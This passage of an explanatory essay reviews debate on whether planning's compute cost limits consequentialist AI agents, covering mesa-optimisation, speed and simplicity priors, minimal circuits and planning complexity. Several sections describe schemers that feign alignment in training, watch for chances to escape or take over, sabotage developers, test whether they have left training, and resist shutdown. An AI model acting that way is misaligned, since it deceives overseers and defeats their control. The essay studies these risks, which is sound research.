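# Whether the compute cost of long-horizon planning limits the emergence of consequentialist AI agents

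## What a consequentialist agent is and why planning costs compute

A consequentialist agent chooses actions based on the outcomes it predicts they will have. The term describes how the agent chooses and implies nothing about consequentialism in ethics, the view that results alone make an act right or wrong. Many arguments about the risks of advanced AI assume that training will produce agents of this kind, with long-term aims. For example, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that systems trained like today's most capable models could learn internally represented goals that generalize beyond their training and conflict with human interests.

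One objection to the idea that consequentialist agents will emerge is that working out distant consequences takes computation, and the amount grows steeply the further ahead a system looks. If training methods or markets favour using less computation, they may produce systems that rely on learned rules of thumb and seldom look far ahead.

### A robot with a parcel

At each junction, a delivery robot in a city can turn left, turn right, go straight on, turn back or wait. Its policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that turns what it observes into one of those five actions. The simplest policy is a fixed route, with the same turns in the same order every day. A heuristic policy responds to the situation using learned rules, such as "if the street ahead is jammed and the address lies to the right, turn right", without ever predicting an arrival time. A planner generates several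 routes when it has to act, predicts how long each would take, and compares them.

The robot with the planner is a consequentialist agent. It turns left because its model of the city predicts an earlier delivery that way. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, likewise defines such an agent as one that does X because it forecasts that X leads to a preferred outcome Y. When outcomes are uncertain, the agent also needs to know how much it prefers one to another. Suppose one route always takes 30 minutes, and another takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and two hours otherwise. Both average 30 minutes, and a robot that ranks arrival times only as earlier or later has no basis for choosing between them.

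Some of the technical literature uses "planning" more broadly. Platt, in the lecture slides *Planning and Learning*, applies it to any computation that uses a model to create or improve a policy, which would include working out the robot's rules overnight from simulated trips. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call that kind background planning and call planning in the narrow sense decision-time planning.

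### Two senses of "consequentialist"

Writers on AI risk disagree about how to identify consequentialism. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a system's internal workings. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the search for a working design was done by its designer and not by the cap. The heuristic robot is not an optimiser either, even if it always delivers on time. A trained network that runs such a search is a learned optimiser, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer.

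The other sense is behavioural. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense*, Nate Soares (2023) says that an AI "wants" an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about how the AI does this internally. Arbital uses the term "pseudoconsequentialist" for systems that pass this test without making forecasts. For example, a program that has learned the video game Pong may only be repeating moves that won before, but "it moves there because that wins" is still a fair description as long as the game stays the same.

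The natural way to test whether such a system has a goal is to change its surroundings. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of the standard risk arguments, describes a rat that has learned to walk three steps and press a lever. If the rat is moved six steps away and still walks three steps and paws the air, it was following a routine. If it walks six and presses the lever, an observer can predict its behaviour better by crediting it with a goal. This is a good test of behaviour, but a rat following the rule "approach the lever until you touch it" would also pass, without comparing any outcomes. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* similarly distinguishes systems that search among candidates from controllers, which may not explicitly represent what they bring about.

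Neither sense implies the other. A planner with an old map can compare routes and still drive to a bridge that the city has demolished, while a heuristic policy trained on enough roadworks may arrive every time without comparing routes. This matters for the objection about compute because the comparison of outcomes uses the compute, but some of the danger requires only the behaviour. Arbital notes that reasoning about convergent instrumental strategies, such as resisting shutdown because a system that is off achieves nothing, relies on "at least pseudoconsequentialism".

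### Planning depth, task length and goal horizon

People call an agent "long-horizon" for three reasons. Planning depth is how many steps ahead the agent computes before it acts. Task length is how long the task takes, often measured by the time a skilled person would need. Goal horizon is how far into the future the agent's intended outcomes extend. The invented cases below show that the three can vary independently.

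| Agent | Planning depth | Task length | Goal horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic robot on a delivery shift | None | Ten hours | The current parcel |
| Chess program | Twenty moves | One hour | The end of the game |
| Robot that picks each turn by a learned estimate of the firm's profit | One step | Ten hours | A year |

The robot in the last row can have a year-long goal horizon and a planning depth of one because its learned estimates already include the later consequences. For each possible turn, it computes where the turn leads and looks up the learned estimate for that place.

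Soares argues that a long task in an unpredictable world keeps presenting new obstacles, and that a system that switches goals at each one will not finish. He therefore considers a system's success at such tasks and its behaving as though it wants things to be "more-or-less the same fact". Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the discussion under the essay that a system may be good at answering "which action would maximise X?" without wanting X in the sense that matters for risk. The system may serve Y just as well if asked about Y, so what it pursues would depend on the request, which a person can change.

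Another participant in that discussion described a training scheme in which the task's horizon is much longer than the period each reward covers. An AI works on a six-month objective, but a human reviews one hour of its actions at a time and rates how good they look for the long-term aim. Training therefore rewards an hour's work that a reviewer will approve of, and the commenter thought an AI trained this way would be far less likely to want the six-month outcome itself. He granted that it might also perform worse.

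Goals also differ in how long they last. In an example from *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a user asks an assistant to make sure a meeting happens next Thursday. The assistant sets reminders and works towards an outcome days away, but its goal came from the prompt and need not last into the next conversation. The takeover stories that the essay examines require preferences that extend past the end of a training episode and stay the same from one episode to the next. An AI's skill at week-long tasks is weak evidence that it has such preferences.

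Success at long tasks does not have to come from deep planning either. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie this success. Scores on a simple test of adaptability had a 0.95 correlation with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. The result is preliminary, and general ability could raise both scores, so the correlation does not show how much planning the tasks took.

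### Counting the routes

With five actions at each junction, the robot has 25 possible sequences of two actions, 125 of three, and 5^d of length d. There are about 9.8 million sequences of ten actions and about 95 trillion of twenty, since doubling the length squares the count. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would take about ten seconds to check all the ten-action sequences and about three years to check all the twenty-action ones. A computer a thousand times faster could search only about four steps further in the same time, because four more steps multiply the work by 625.

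Uncertainty increases the number of possible courses of events. If an agent can choose among five actions at each step, and each action can turn out in two ways, such as a clear street or a traffic jam, then each step branches ten ways and ten steps have ten billion possible courses.

Checking every sequence takes more computation than any other way to plan, though, and no route finder does it. Many sequences lead to the same junction, so a planner can remember the fastest way to each junction and drop the slower ones. In a district with 400 junctions, twenty rounds of updating over five actions take 400 × 5 × 20 = 40,000 small calculations. This method works as long as the planner can list the possible situations. If the best route also depends on which of 100 streets have jams, there are 2^100 traffic patterns, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros, which is too many to list. Complexity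 theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the computation they require grows, sets limits on how much better algorithms can help here.

Learned guidance is another way to reduce the compute that planning needs. If a trained network picks two plausible actions at each junction, twenty steps leave 2^20 sequences, about a million instead of 95 trillion. However, the planner can then never find a route that includes a turn the network left out. Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, notes that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, combines search and learned guesses in this way. He adds that planning had done best in narrow, known domains such as board games and had struggled where there are very many possible states and actions, or where chance and hidden information play a large part.

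### Paying in training or paying at run time

Developers pay for training compute before they release a system, and they or their customers pay for run-time compute whenever the system acts. Most training uses gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters in many small steps, each in the direction that improves its score on the training task. In reinforcement learning, the score is reward. For example, a delivery robot receives more reward for faster deliveries, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely.

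A forward pass is one run of an input through a trained network, and it has a fixed number of sequential steps. Ivan Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, gives an illustrative budget of at most 50 serial steps, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each. A robot with that network uses up to five billion operations per pass, whether the street is empty or gridlocked. Language models can get around the fixed number of steps because they produce text piece by piece, with a forward pass for each piece, and every pass can use the text produced by earlier ones. Written reasoning, the text a model produces to work through a problem before it answers, therefore allows a much longer chain of computation, but the compute required grows with the length of the text.

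Training and use both take compute, and a developer can move planning from one to the other. Millidge contrasts direct optimisation, which solves each problem afresh, with amortised optimisation, in which a network learns from many solved cases to go straight from problem to answer. We can call the results of planning that a policy has learned to reproduce in this way stored planning. If training takes T units of compute, a fresh plan takes P and a forward pass takes f, storing the planning uses less compute in total once the number of decisions exceeds T / (P − f). If training takes as much compute as ten million fresh plans, and a forward pass takes a thousandth as much as one plan, a fleet that makes 500,000 turning decisions a day reaches that threshold in about 20 days.

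A stored policy saves compute, but it handles new cases only as well as it generalises from its training cases. Millidge doubts that current networks generalise accurately very far beyond those cases. A planner, by contrast, can work out new routes when given a new map.

### The claim in four steps

The claim that the cost of planning will keep dangerous agents from emerging needs four things to be true.

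1. Long planning is expensive. This fails wherever the structure of a problem, or good learned guidance, makes deep planning cheap.
2. Training or competition charges for the expense. Gradient descent sends no bill for a forward pass, which costs the same whatever the network computes in it. Vendrov locates the charge in what the network gives up: compute and memory that go into search could have gone into running a better policy. At run time the charge is money and delay, and customers may be willing to pay.
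3. Cheaper policies perform nearly as well. This is plausible on streets the robot has driven a thousand times and less so in an unfamiliar city. Vendrov himself makes an exception for settings such as randomised mazes, where there are few regularities for a rule of thumb to exploit.
4. The cheaper policies are not consequentialist in the sense that causes worry.

Someone who gives each step four chances in five, and treats them as independent, should give the whole claim about 41 per cent.

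People who argue from compute limits tend to pass quickly over the fourth step. *Malign generalization without internal search* imagines a lunar lander that does no search and has only learned rules for firing its thrusters based on where it sees red ground. Because it trained only on red landing pads, it steers competently into a red crater when the pad is blue. Langosco, Koch and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), reported real game-playing agents that stayed capable and goal-directed in new settings while pursuing the wrong goal. Evan Hubinger replied to the lander example that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk still seem to need real optimisation, though he remained "pretty uncertain about that". They disagree about how capable an agent can become through rules alone, and the lander example is too simple to resolve this.

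### Three answers

Vendrov comes closest to saying that planning takes too much compute for such agents to emerge. He expects gradient descent under a fixed compute budget to find something like "a diffuse bundle of heuristics" more often than a search procedure. He is partly arguing against the compression argument that training favours search because a short search procedure can replace a long list of rules. But he limits his conclusion to search and says training could still select for goal-directed behaviour and internal representations of outcomes. His argument therefore applies to the first sense of "consequentialist" but doesn't affect most of the second.

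The opposite view is that the compute needed for planning does not prevent consequentialist agents from emerging, because hard tasks justify using it. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that consequentialism is a fairly simple and effective way to accomplish goals, so whatever accomplishes goals efficiently tends to approximate it. Soares adds that a research plan written in advance, with a branch for every possible experimental result, would be too large to compute or store. A reasoner that processes only the results that actually occur needs far less compute and storage, so limited compute becomes a reason to use one. Richard Ngo responds to Wentworth by applying his argument to a list of tasks, from winning at chess to taking over the galaxy. He observes that the argument plainly fails for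 chess and gives no way to tell where on the list it begins to hold. He agrees that highly agentic systems would do the tasks better, but doubts that doing them very well requires such systems.

The remaining answer is that the compute planning requires changes the form these agents take. Millidge thinks a mostly amortised hybrid is the most likely design, though he is highly uncertain. His model is people, who act on habit in familiar or distracting conditions and plan when a task is new and they have the energy. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* compares current networks to a chess grandmaster with one second per move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower search. A delivery robot built this way would follow rules on most days and compare routes only when a bridge closed. If that happened on one trip in a hundred, the robot would use a hundredth as much compute for planning as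 one that planned every trip, and it would still be a consequentialist agent on the trips it planned.

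## Arguments about which programs training selects

The best-known reason to expect training to produce planners is the compression argument, which is that a planner can be a very short program. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training methods generally favour simple policies over complicated ones that score equally well. When a task demands complicated behaviour, the shortest program that produces it may be a search procedure plus a goal, because the system can then work out each action when it needs it.

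Suppose the way out of a maze passes 5,000 junctions with two exits each (the numbers here are invented). A list of the correct turns takes 5,000 bits, one for each junction, while a program that can solve any maze might take 2,000. A training method that favours short descriptions could then pick the maze-solver even if training used only this one maze. With a hundred such mazes, the lists take 500,000 bits and the solver still takes 2,000. But description length leaves out the work a program does when it runs, and the solver does far more of it. Reading a turn from a list is one lookup, while finding the same turn can mean exploring thousands of dead ends.

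The paper also argues from variety, and this argument does not depend on description length. It measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Let P be the bits that training can supply in total, and N the number of situations that each need a completely different policy. Let x be the bits that a search at run time adds in each situation, and f(x) the bits that training must spend to build a search that good. Each situation then receives

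(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. Take P = 10,000 and a search that adds 10 bits and takes 1,000 to build. With ten situations, a policy made only of rules gets 1,000 bits in each, and a policy with the search gets 910. With a thousand situations, the rules get 10 bits each and the search version gets 19. The two break even at a hundred situations.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its most doubtful assumption is that the situations have nothing in common. The rule "avoid the bridge at rush hour" helps a delivery robot on hundreds of routes, and every such rule lowers the effective N. Hubinger and colleagues also concede that developers in 2019 spent far more compute on training most models than on running them, which favoured networks of tuned heuristics. And because gradient descent changes a network in small steps, it may never produce a search procedure if a partial one doesn't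 improve the score.

### Search under a fixed compute budget

Ivan Vendrov replies in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* that the compression argument relies on the wrong measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that does the job. This measure ignores running time, so a program that finishes in a millisecond can score the same as one that runs until the end of the universe. Vendrov thinks the measure feels natural because human programmers' time is worth more than the computer's, so they write short programs, and with no limit on compute the shortest program is usually some form of search. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. It is probably about the shortest sorting program, but it takes 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

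The developer fixes the size of the computation before training, and gradient descent then looks for the parameters that give the best approximate answer within that limit. Vendrov's example network has 50 serial steps and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Replacing a policy with a search for a policy shortens the description, but a large network already has room for a long one, and the search uses more steps and memory, which are scarce. He adds that gradient descent selects for short descriptions too weakly, if at all, to outweigh this disadvantage.

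Planning inside a forward pass therefore takes up steps that the network could use for something else. Suppose that comparing ten routes takes 20 of the robot's 50 steps. Those steps can't also be used to recognise a traffic jam or estimate how fast it will clear. Training will keep the comparison only if it raises reward more than the best other use of the same 20 steps, and on familiar streets a better estimate of the traffic would probably raise it more. If the network has steps to spare, planning displaces little and the argument is weak. Adding parameters to each layer does not help much, since it makes room for more rules without adding steps.

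Vendrov makes an exception for randomised mazes, where no good shortcut competes with search for compute, so a bias towards simplicity could determine which program training selects. He also allows that training could produce a controller such as a thermostat, which compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference without considering alternatives. He distinguishes gradient descent from evolution, which many writers cite as a process that produced planners. A genome is far too small to list a brain's connections, so evolution had to select for compact descriptions. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it sets every parameter directly, as Hubinger and colleagues had also observed. Vendrov thinks future training methods might have a similar bottleneck, for instance if developers spread training across many computers with slow links between them.

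### Which kind of simplicity training favours

Much of this dispute depends on what "simple" means. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, complains that discussions of simplicity are often "problematically vague" about both what it is and how training is supposed to select for it. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical review of the best-known theory of learning by short programs, explains that every computable predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, so one can describe any of them as favoring simplicity. Evidence that neural networks are biased toward simple functions therefore does little to settle the dispute unless someone specifies how simplicity is measured.

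In the discussion under his essay, Vendrov proposed that large networks generalise because gradient descent favours solutions with a low norm, roughly the overall size of the weights. He considered this different from favouring short programs. Two later theorems address this distinction, which seems to depend on whether the network can use the same weights repeatedly.

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studied residual networks, a common design in which each layer adds a correction to the result of the one before. He linked a weighted sum of their parameters to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the same function. A circuit here is an arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates in which each gate computes once, so its size is the number of operations. The link is loose, so minimising Jacot's measure might yield a circuit with a million gates where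 a thousand would do. Still, repetition increases any measure of this kind. A search that tests a thousand routes needs something like a thousand copies of the part that tests one. Jacot notes that small circuits are a poor substitute for short programs when a program's running time far exceeds its length, and search is a standard case.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a very different result for looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly for as many steps as they need. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest norm of a looped network that computes it approaches K / log₂ K, counted in units of the smallest weight the network can store. A function whose shortest program has about a million bits (2^20) needs about 52,000 such units. Because the loop reuses the same weights, testing a thousand routes takes hardly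 any more weight than testing one, as the compression argument requires. However, the theorem describes the network with the smallest norm, which gradient descent may not find. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, also leave open whether networks' bias extends to all short programs.

Vendrov's argument looks strongest for a single pass through an ordinary network. It looks weaker for networks that loop. A language model that writes out its reasoning is in effect a looping network, because it runs the same weights again for each token.

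Another version of the compression argument is based on volume. Training starts from random parameters, so if simple behaviours fill more of the space of possible parameters, training should find them more often. Vendrov's counterexample is a network consisting of one square matrix. Each of the simpler behaviours, in which the matrix loses information, fills more of the space than any single behaviour that preserves information. But a random matrix is almost certain to preserve information, so the pull towards the simpler behaviours is negligible. Musat found a related obstacle in looped networks whose weights are drawn independently at random. As these networks grow, either almost none have a small norm or almost none ever produce an output. Earlier work on networks without loops was more favourable to the volume argument.

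### What counts as search

John Wentworth objected, in the discussion under Vendrov's essay, that people who worry about learned optimisers mean something different by "search" than Vendrov does. Vendrov means a process that evaluates candidates and returns the best, and he calls a process more search-like the more candidates it considers. Wentworth means a process that accepts any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. He considers listing actions and checking their consequences an extremely inefficient way to do this.

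Wentworth's argument for expecting such a process to emerge begins with reusable heuristics. If the delivery robot ignores all the buildings, the shortest way to any address is a straight line, and the robot can use the length of that line to choose which streets to try first. This estimate works for every address in every city. The same method, dropping a constraint to get an easier problem, also works on problems that don't involve streets. Heuristics like this depend on the environment much more than on the goal, so a system can keep them when its goal changes.

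He also argues that, because problems break into smaller ones, training that favours compact policies would tend to favour a search that accepts any goal. To cross the city, the robot must reach a bridge, and to reach the bridge it must first get out of a one-way system. A procedure that accepts any start and any destination can call itself on each of these parts, unlike one built for a single destination.

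Vendrov accepted much of this and added Wentworth's arguments to the caveats in his essay. He said that general ways of producing heuristics were a strong reason to expect something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that uses heuristics to estimate distances. He thought the argument from smaller problems applied only to recurrent networks, which can run one component repeatedly, and not to the transformers then in use.

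Some of the remaining disagreement is about what the word "search" means. Gauss–Jordan elimination, a textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the solution without trying any candidates, and Vendrov finds it strange to call that search. He would even describe human problem-solving as "not very search-like", because people evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities and rely on abstraction and analogy for the rest. Wentworth considers human planning a central case of search. When another commenter objected that Wentworth's definition would include a lookup table, he replied that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems.

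The compute that planning requires depends mostly on how many candidate plans a system considers. A system that considers thirty well-chosen plans needs little compute and still counts as a planner. Vendrov's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that training produces brute-force search, but it is much weaker as an argument against the kind of planning people do.

### The speed cost of a hidden goal

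If training has a speed prior, meaning a bias towards programs that need less computation, it might select against schemers, an especially dangerous kind of planner. A schemer is an AI with a long-term goal of its own that performs well in training only so that it can keep the goal and gain power later. Carlsmith describes three kinds of extra reasoning that a schemer does and an honest system can skip. The schemer must conclude that doing well in training serves its goal. It must keep checking whether the time has come to escape or take over. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it must plan the sabotage and keep its cover stories consistent.

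Carlsmith thinks a schemer probably needs little computation to decide to play along, but checking for an opportunity to stop could take a lot, at least for systems only somewhat more capable than people. He compares it to planning a crime in a police state where officers constantly set traps and control much of what the criminal can find out. A schemer that gives this too much thought loses reward on its task, and one that waits too long gives people time to make AI safe.

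Carlsmith imagines a network with fewer than 10,000 serial steps per input and a schemer that needs ten of them to decide to play along, which takes about 0.1 per cent of the compute. A schemer's goal can also be simpler than the one its developers intended, which saves parameters. But he estimates that a concept such as honesty takes up at most a millionth of the parameters in a trillion-parameter network, or 0.0001 per cent, and he doubts that so small a saving outweighs the lost compute. The two percentages measure different resources, and nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy, since a network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or remember its conclusion. His best guess is that the extra compute outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. He gives this little weight, because other factors, such as when developers stop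 training, could matter far more than either.

*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, an anonymous essay from 2022, tries to work out how a bias towards fast programs trades off against a bias towards simple ones. It compares an honest system, which stores an approximation of the training goal and pursues it directly, with two designs for a schemer. The first schemer stores both the training goal and a goal of its own, and checks whether it has left training, for example by looking for the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise yet. This design is longer and slower than the honest one, so neither bias favours it. The second schemer stores only a very simple goal and works out afresh in every episode what its trainers want, so it has a shorter description than the honest system but takes longer to run. Whether training selects this schemer or the honest system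 depends on whether the two biases together penalise storing a fact more than deriving it again. The essay tentatively suggests that they usually penalise storage less, because deriving a fact by search means considering wrong answers along the way, but it describes this intuition as vague.

Gradient descent alone can't apply this pressure, because it doesn't change the number of layers, but developers apply it when they decide how long a system may run. The essay suggests starting with very few steps and adding more only until the system does its task well, which might leave a schemer no time to work out its strategy. The pressure would disappear if the system had a memory that lasted between episodes, since it could reason once and reuse the result. The essay also quotes a practical objection from Evan Hubinger. If small size stands in for speed, a speed prior picks the smallest network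 that fits the training data, and networks of about that size generalise unusually badly.

### The smallest circuit for a task

Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018) considered selection for efficiency in its purest form, and asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain an agent that solves it only because doing so serves the agent's own ends. He suspected not, because if the agent reasons its way to the conclusion that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could skip the reasoning and simply predict well. But he had no proof. The natural proof would take any such circuit and cut out the unnecessary part, but if the circuit is cryptographically scrambled, no efficient procedure can find that part. He also thought the question had little direct importance, because almost all realistic training includes a strong bias towards simplicity.

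In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argued that the smallest circuit can be unsafe, given two assumptions. He calls a policy "deceptive" if it generalises in a way that leads to a harmful failure in some situation.

1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit with a good average score on them has to learn. The tasks might have the form "label this picture, given these labelled examples". For each task, the circuit searches for a suitable policy and then runs it. Call this circuit L.
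2. Suppose that on at least one of the tasks, L finds and runs a deceptive policy. L itself is as small as possible, but this does not force it to look for small or fast policies. It may look for simple ones.
3. Combine all the tasks into one. Each episode of the combined task draws one of the original tasks at random, with equal chances, and keeps that task's starting conditions, actions and rewards. No episode crosses from one original task into another.
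4. The expected score on the combined task equals the average score on the original tasks. If a circuit scores 9, 8 and 4 on three tasks, its expected score on the combination is 7. A circuit therefore reaches the required score on the combined task exactly when it reaches it on the set.
5. The smallest circuit that does so is L again. Some episodes come from the task on which L runs a deceptive policy, so the smallest circuit for the combined task is deceptive.

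The proof's steps are valid, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on its assumptions. One commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception, so any other trait could take its place. It also doesn't use the fact that L searches. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can misbehave, so can the smallest circuit for a single task.

It is harder to say whether the smallest circuit would learn at all. Another commenter asked why it wouldn't just contain good policies, since running a known policy takes less work than finding one. Hubinger answered that a table of policies grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure stays the same size. If each stored policy takes 1,000 gates and the learning procedure takes 10 million, the learning procedure is smaller once there are more than 10,000 tasks. The commenter conceded that a table would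 eventually be larger but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to beat learning.

Vendrov rejects the assumption too, at least for modern tasks and networks. He adds that Hubinger asks whether a penalty on computation can rule out deception altogether, while Vendrov's own essay is about what training does by default. Hubinger does not claim that the result applies directly to real machine learning. But it does show a weakness in the idea that penalizing computation will keep AI safe, because the penalty applies to the system that training selects and does not necessarily apply to whatever that system finds by its own search.

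### Steering without search

Even if training favours heuristics, it must still be shown that heuristic policies are not consequentialist in the worrying sense, which is the fourth step of the claim about compute. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

Vendrov gives AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, as an example of high performance without search. He thinks it very probably does not compare many possibilities before it acts. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches tens of thousands of positions before each move. Its policy network can also play without search, and Vendrov is less sure what to expect in that case. The network was trained to imitate the results of search, so it might go wrong in similar ways. If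 so, training a policy to imitate planning avoids the compute that planning needs at run time, but the policy may still pursue the same aim.

Heuristic policies probably fail differently from planners in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red, and then meets mazes with blue doors and other red objects. A planner whose goal is "reach something red" will reach the red objects even through unfamiliar corridors, because it works out its actions from the goal each time. A policy with the rule "turn towards red" will reach them if the way is clear but may get stuck behind a wall. Vendrov likewise thinks search is more likely to fail catastrophically at a given level of capability, though he thinks either could be lethal in a capable enough system. A heuristic policy with rules for every common kind of wall would rarely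 get stuck, and would then be about as dangerous as the planner.

Steering over long periods also doesn't require a system with a long-term goal. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI proposes one step at a time and aims only to get that step approved. If the person can recognise good steps but not invent them, the AI does best by proposing steps that actually lead to the money. If the AI can fool the person, Carlsmith expects plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans that lead to an AI takeover. He grants that some tasks may be too hard to check and that someone could easily turn such a system into a long-term planner. He also thinks developers may well train AIs with long-term goals anyway.

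*Two Tales of AI Takeover* doubts that AIs will have lasting goals, because an AI can pursue some outcome in every episode without pursuing the same outcome in all of them. An assistant that arranges a meeting is pursuing an outcome in that episode, but the takeover stories require an AI that pursues the same outcome across episodes.

The essay also uses the compression argument against scheming. A schemer needs everything a helpful assistant needs, including a model of what its trainers want, plus a lasting goal and some way to watch for opportunities, so it is hard to see why the schemer would be the simpler program. Some writers reply that training is likely to produce a schemer because a vast number of different goals would make an AI scheme. The essay answers with a parody by Quintin Pope, another critic of these arguments. There are countless llamas that an image generator could draw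 in its early layers and erase before drawing the requested picture, but nobody concludes from this that image generators secretly draw llamas.

The essay grants that an AI with a temporary goal would have some reason to make the goal permanent, since it is more likely to achieve a goal that it keeps. But the AI might not act on that reason. People who want money have some reason to rob a badly guarded bank, and most of them don't, because they care about other things as well.

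A commenter under the essay described how an AI's goal could last even if training did not instill it. In this scenario, an unlucky typo in a page of text gives one copy of an AI a harmful goal. That copy breaks into other computers, starts more copies and gives each the same page. This scenario requires a very capable AI and very poor security, but it is a fair objection to treating temporary goals as safe.

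### What reasoning models change

Developers train reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o-series, to use written reasoning. These models do better on hard problems when they reason for longer, and customers pay for the extra compute. This is evidence against the prediction that search would be too inefficient for leading AI systems to use.

These models also weaken two premises of Vendrov's argument. A model that can write more has no fixed limit on compute for each decision, and it resembles a looped network, in which a short program that runs for a long time can have an advantage. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated this in 2019, arguing that a system that can save and recall intermediate results faces a smaller implicit penalty on running time. Planning in written reasoning still uses compute, but training does not penalise that use unless the developer adds a penalty for long answers.

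Better results from longer reasoning do not show that a model has an explicit inner goal. Longer reasoning also helps with long division, where the model carries out more steps without comparing outcomes. Some reasoning models do plan, by listing options, predicting their results and choosing between them. Even then, the goal usually comes from the prompt or from a separate program that checks the answers, and a person can change either. Alignment researchers who had doubted that training would produce learned optimisers made this argument when others cited the o-series as evidence against them. They said they had always expected more thinking to give better results, but doubted that a network would contain a goal that someone could locate and replace.

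If goals remain that easy to change in much more capable systems, planning could become common without producing the AIs described in the takeover stories. It would be evidence against this if a model pursued an aim nobody requested across unrelated prompts, or if researchers could change what a model pursues by editing a representation of a goal inside the network. Researchers have found planning inside some networks trained on games, but a network can plan towards whatever goal its current situation supplies.

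## Theorems on how hard planning is and how much of it a task requires

The dispute over what training selects depends partly on how much more computation search takes than rules, and neither side had proved how large the difference is. Complexity theory provides proofs of how much computation a problem requires, whichever method a system uses. For planning, the amount can grow so fast with the problem's size that no computer could finish the computation for large problems. But these results cover the hardest problems of each size, and everyday problems may be far easier. Recent theorems on reinforcement learning also show that, on some tasks, no policy can succeed if it computes too little before it acts.

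### Decision processes

Most of these theorems concern the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. For the delivery robot, a state might be the junction where it stands, and the reward might be −1 for every minute until it delivers the parcel. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the robot gains nothing by remembering how it reached the junction.

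In a partially observed decision process, the agent receives observations that depend on the state, rather than the state itself. For example, it might receive a camera image of one street and have to infer from all its observations so far which other streets are likely to have jams.

A problem is in the class P if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Fully observed decision processes are in P if the planner can list all the states, as it can in the district with 400 junctions. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that these problems are also P-complete, meaning they are among the hardest in P. Highly parallel computers most likely can't solve such problems quickly, because much of the work has to be done in sequence. They can quickly solve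 the deterministic versions, in which each action has only one possible result.

This matters for planning inside a forward pass, where a network can do many computations in parallel but few in sequence. A 50-layer network might find the best routes through a fairly large city where nothing happens by chance. If traffic jams occur at random, it most likely can't find exactly optimal routes once the city is large enough. Written reasoning loosens this limit by adding sequential steps.

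### Short descriptions and hidden states

A planning problem often has too many states to list, even when its description fits on a page. A hundred streets, for example, can have 2^100 traffic patterns. Bylander studied such problems in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994). STRIPS is a notation that describes a problem using conditions that are either true or false, such as "the gate is open". It specifies which conditions hold at the start and which ones the agent wants to hold. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. The agent always knows which conditions hold, and the effects of its actions are certain.

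Bylander proved that deciding whether such a problem has any solution is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two postconditions. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. The PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and every known method for solving them takes exponential time in the worst case.

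The proof that the problem is in PSPACE uses a method that needs less memory but more time. Suppose a computer has to find out whether 1,000 steps are enough to get from state A to state B. It tries every state in turn as a halfway point and checks whether 500 steps are enough to get from A to that state and another 500 to get from there to B. It splits each of those checks in the same way, and after ten splits it is checking single actions. It only has to store a few states for each level of splitting, but it may repeat the same work an enormous number of times. To show that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, Bylander translated the steps of an arbitrary computer with limited memory into STRIPS actions, so that a plan exists exactly when the computer accepts its input.

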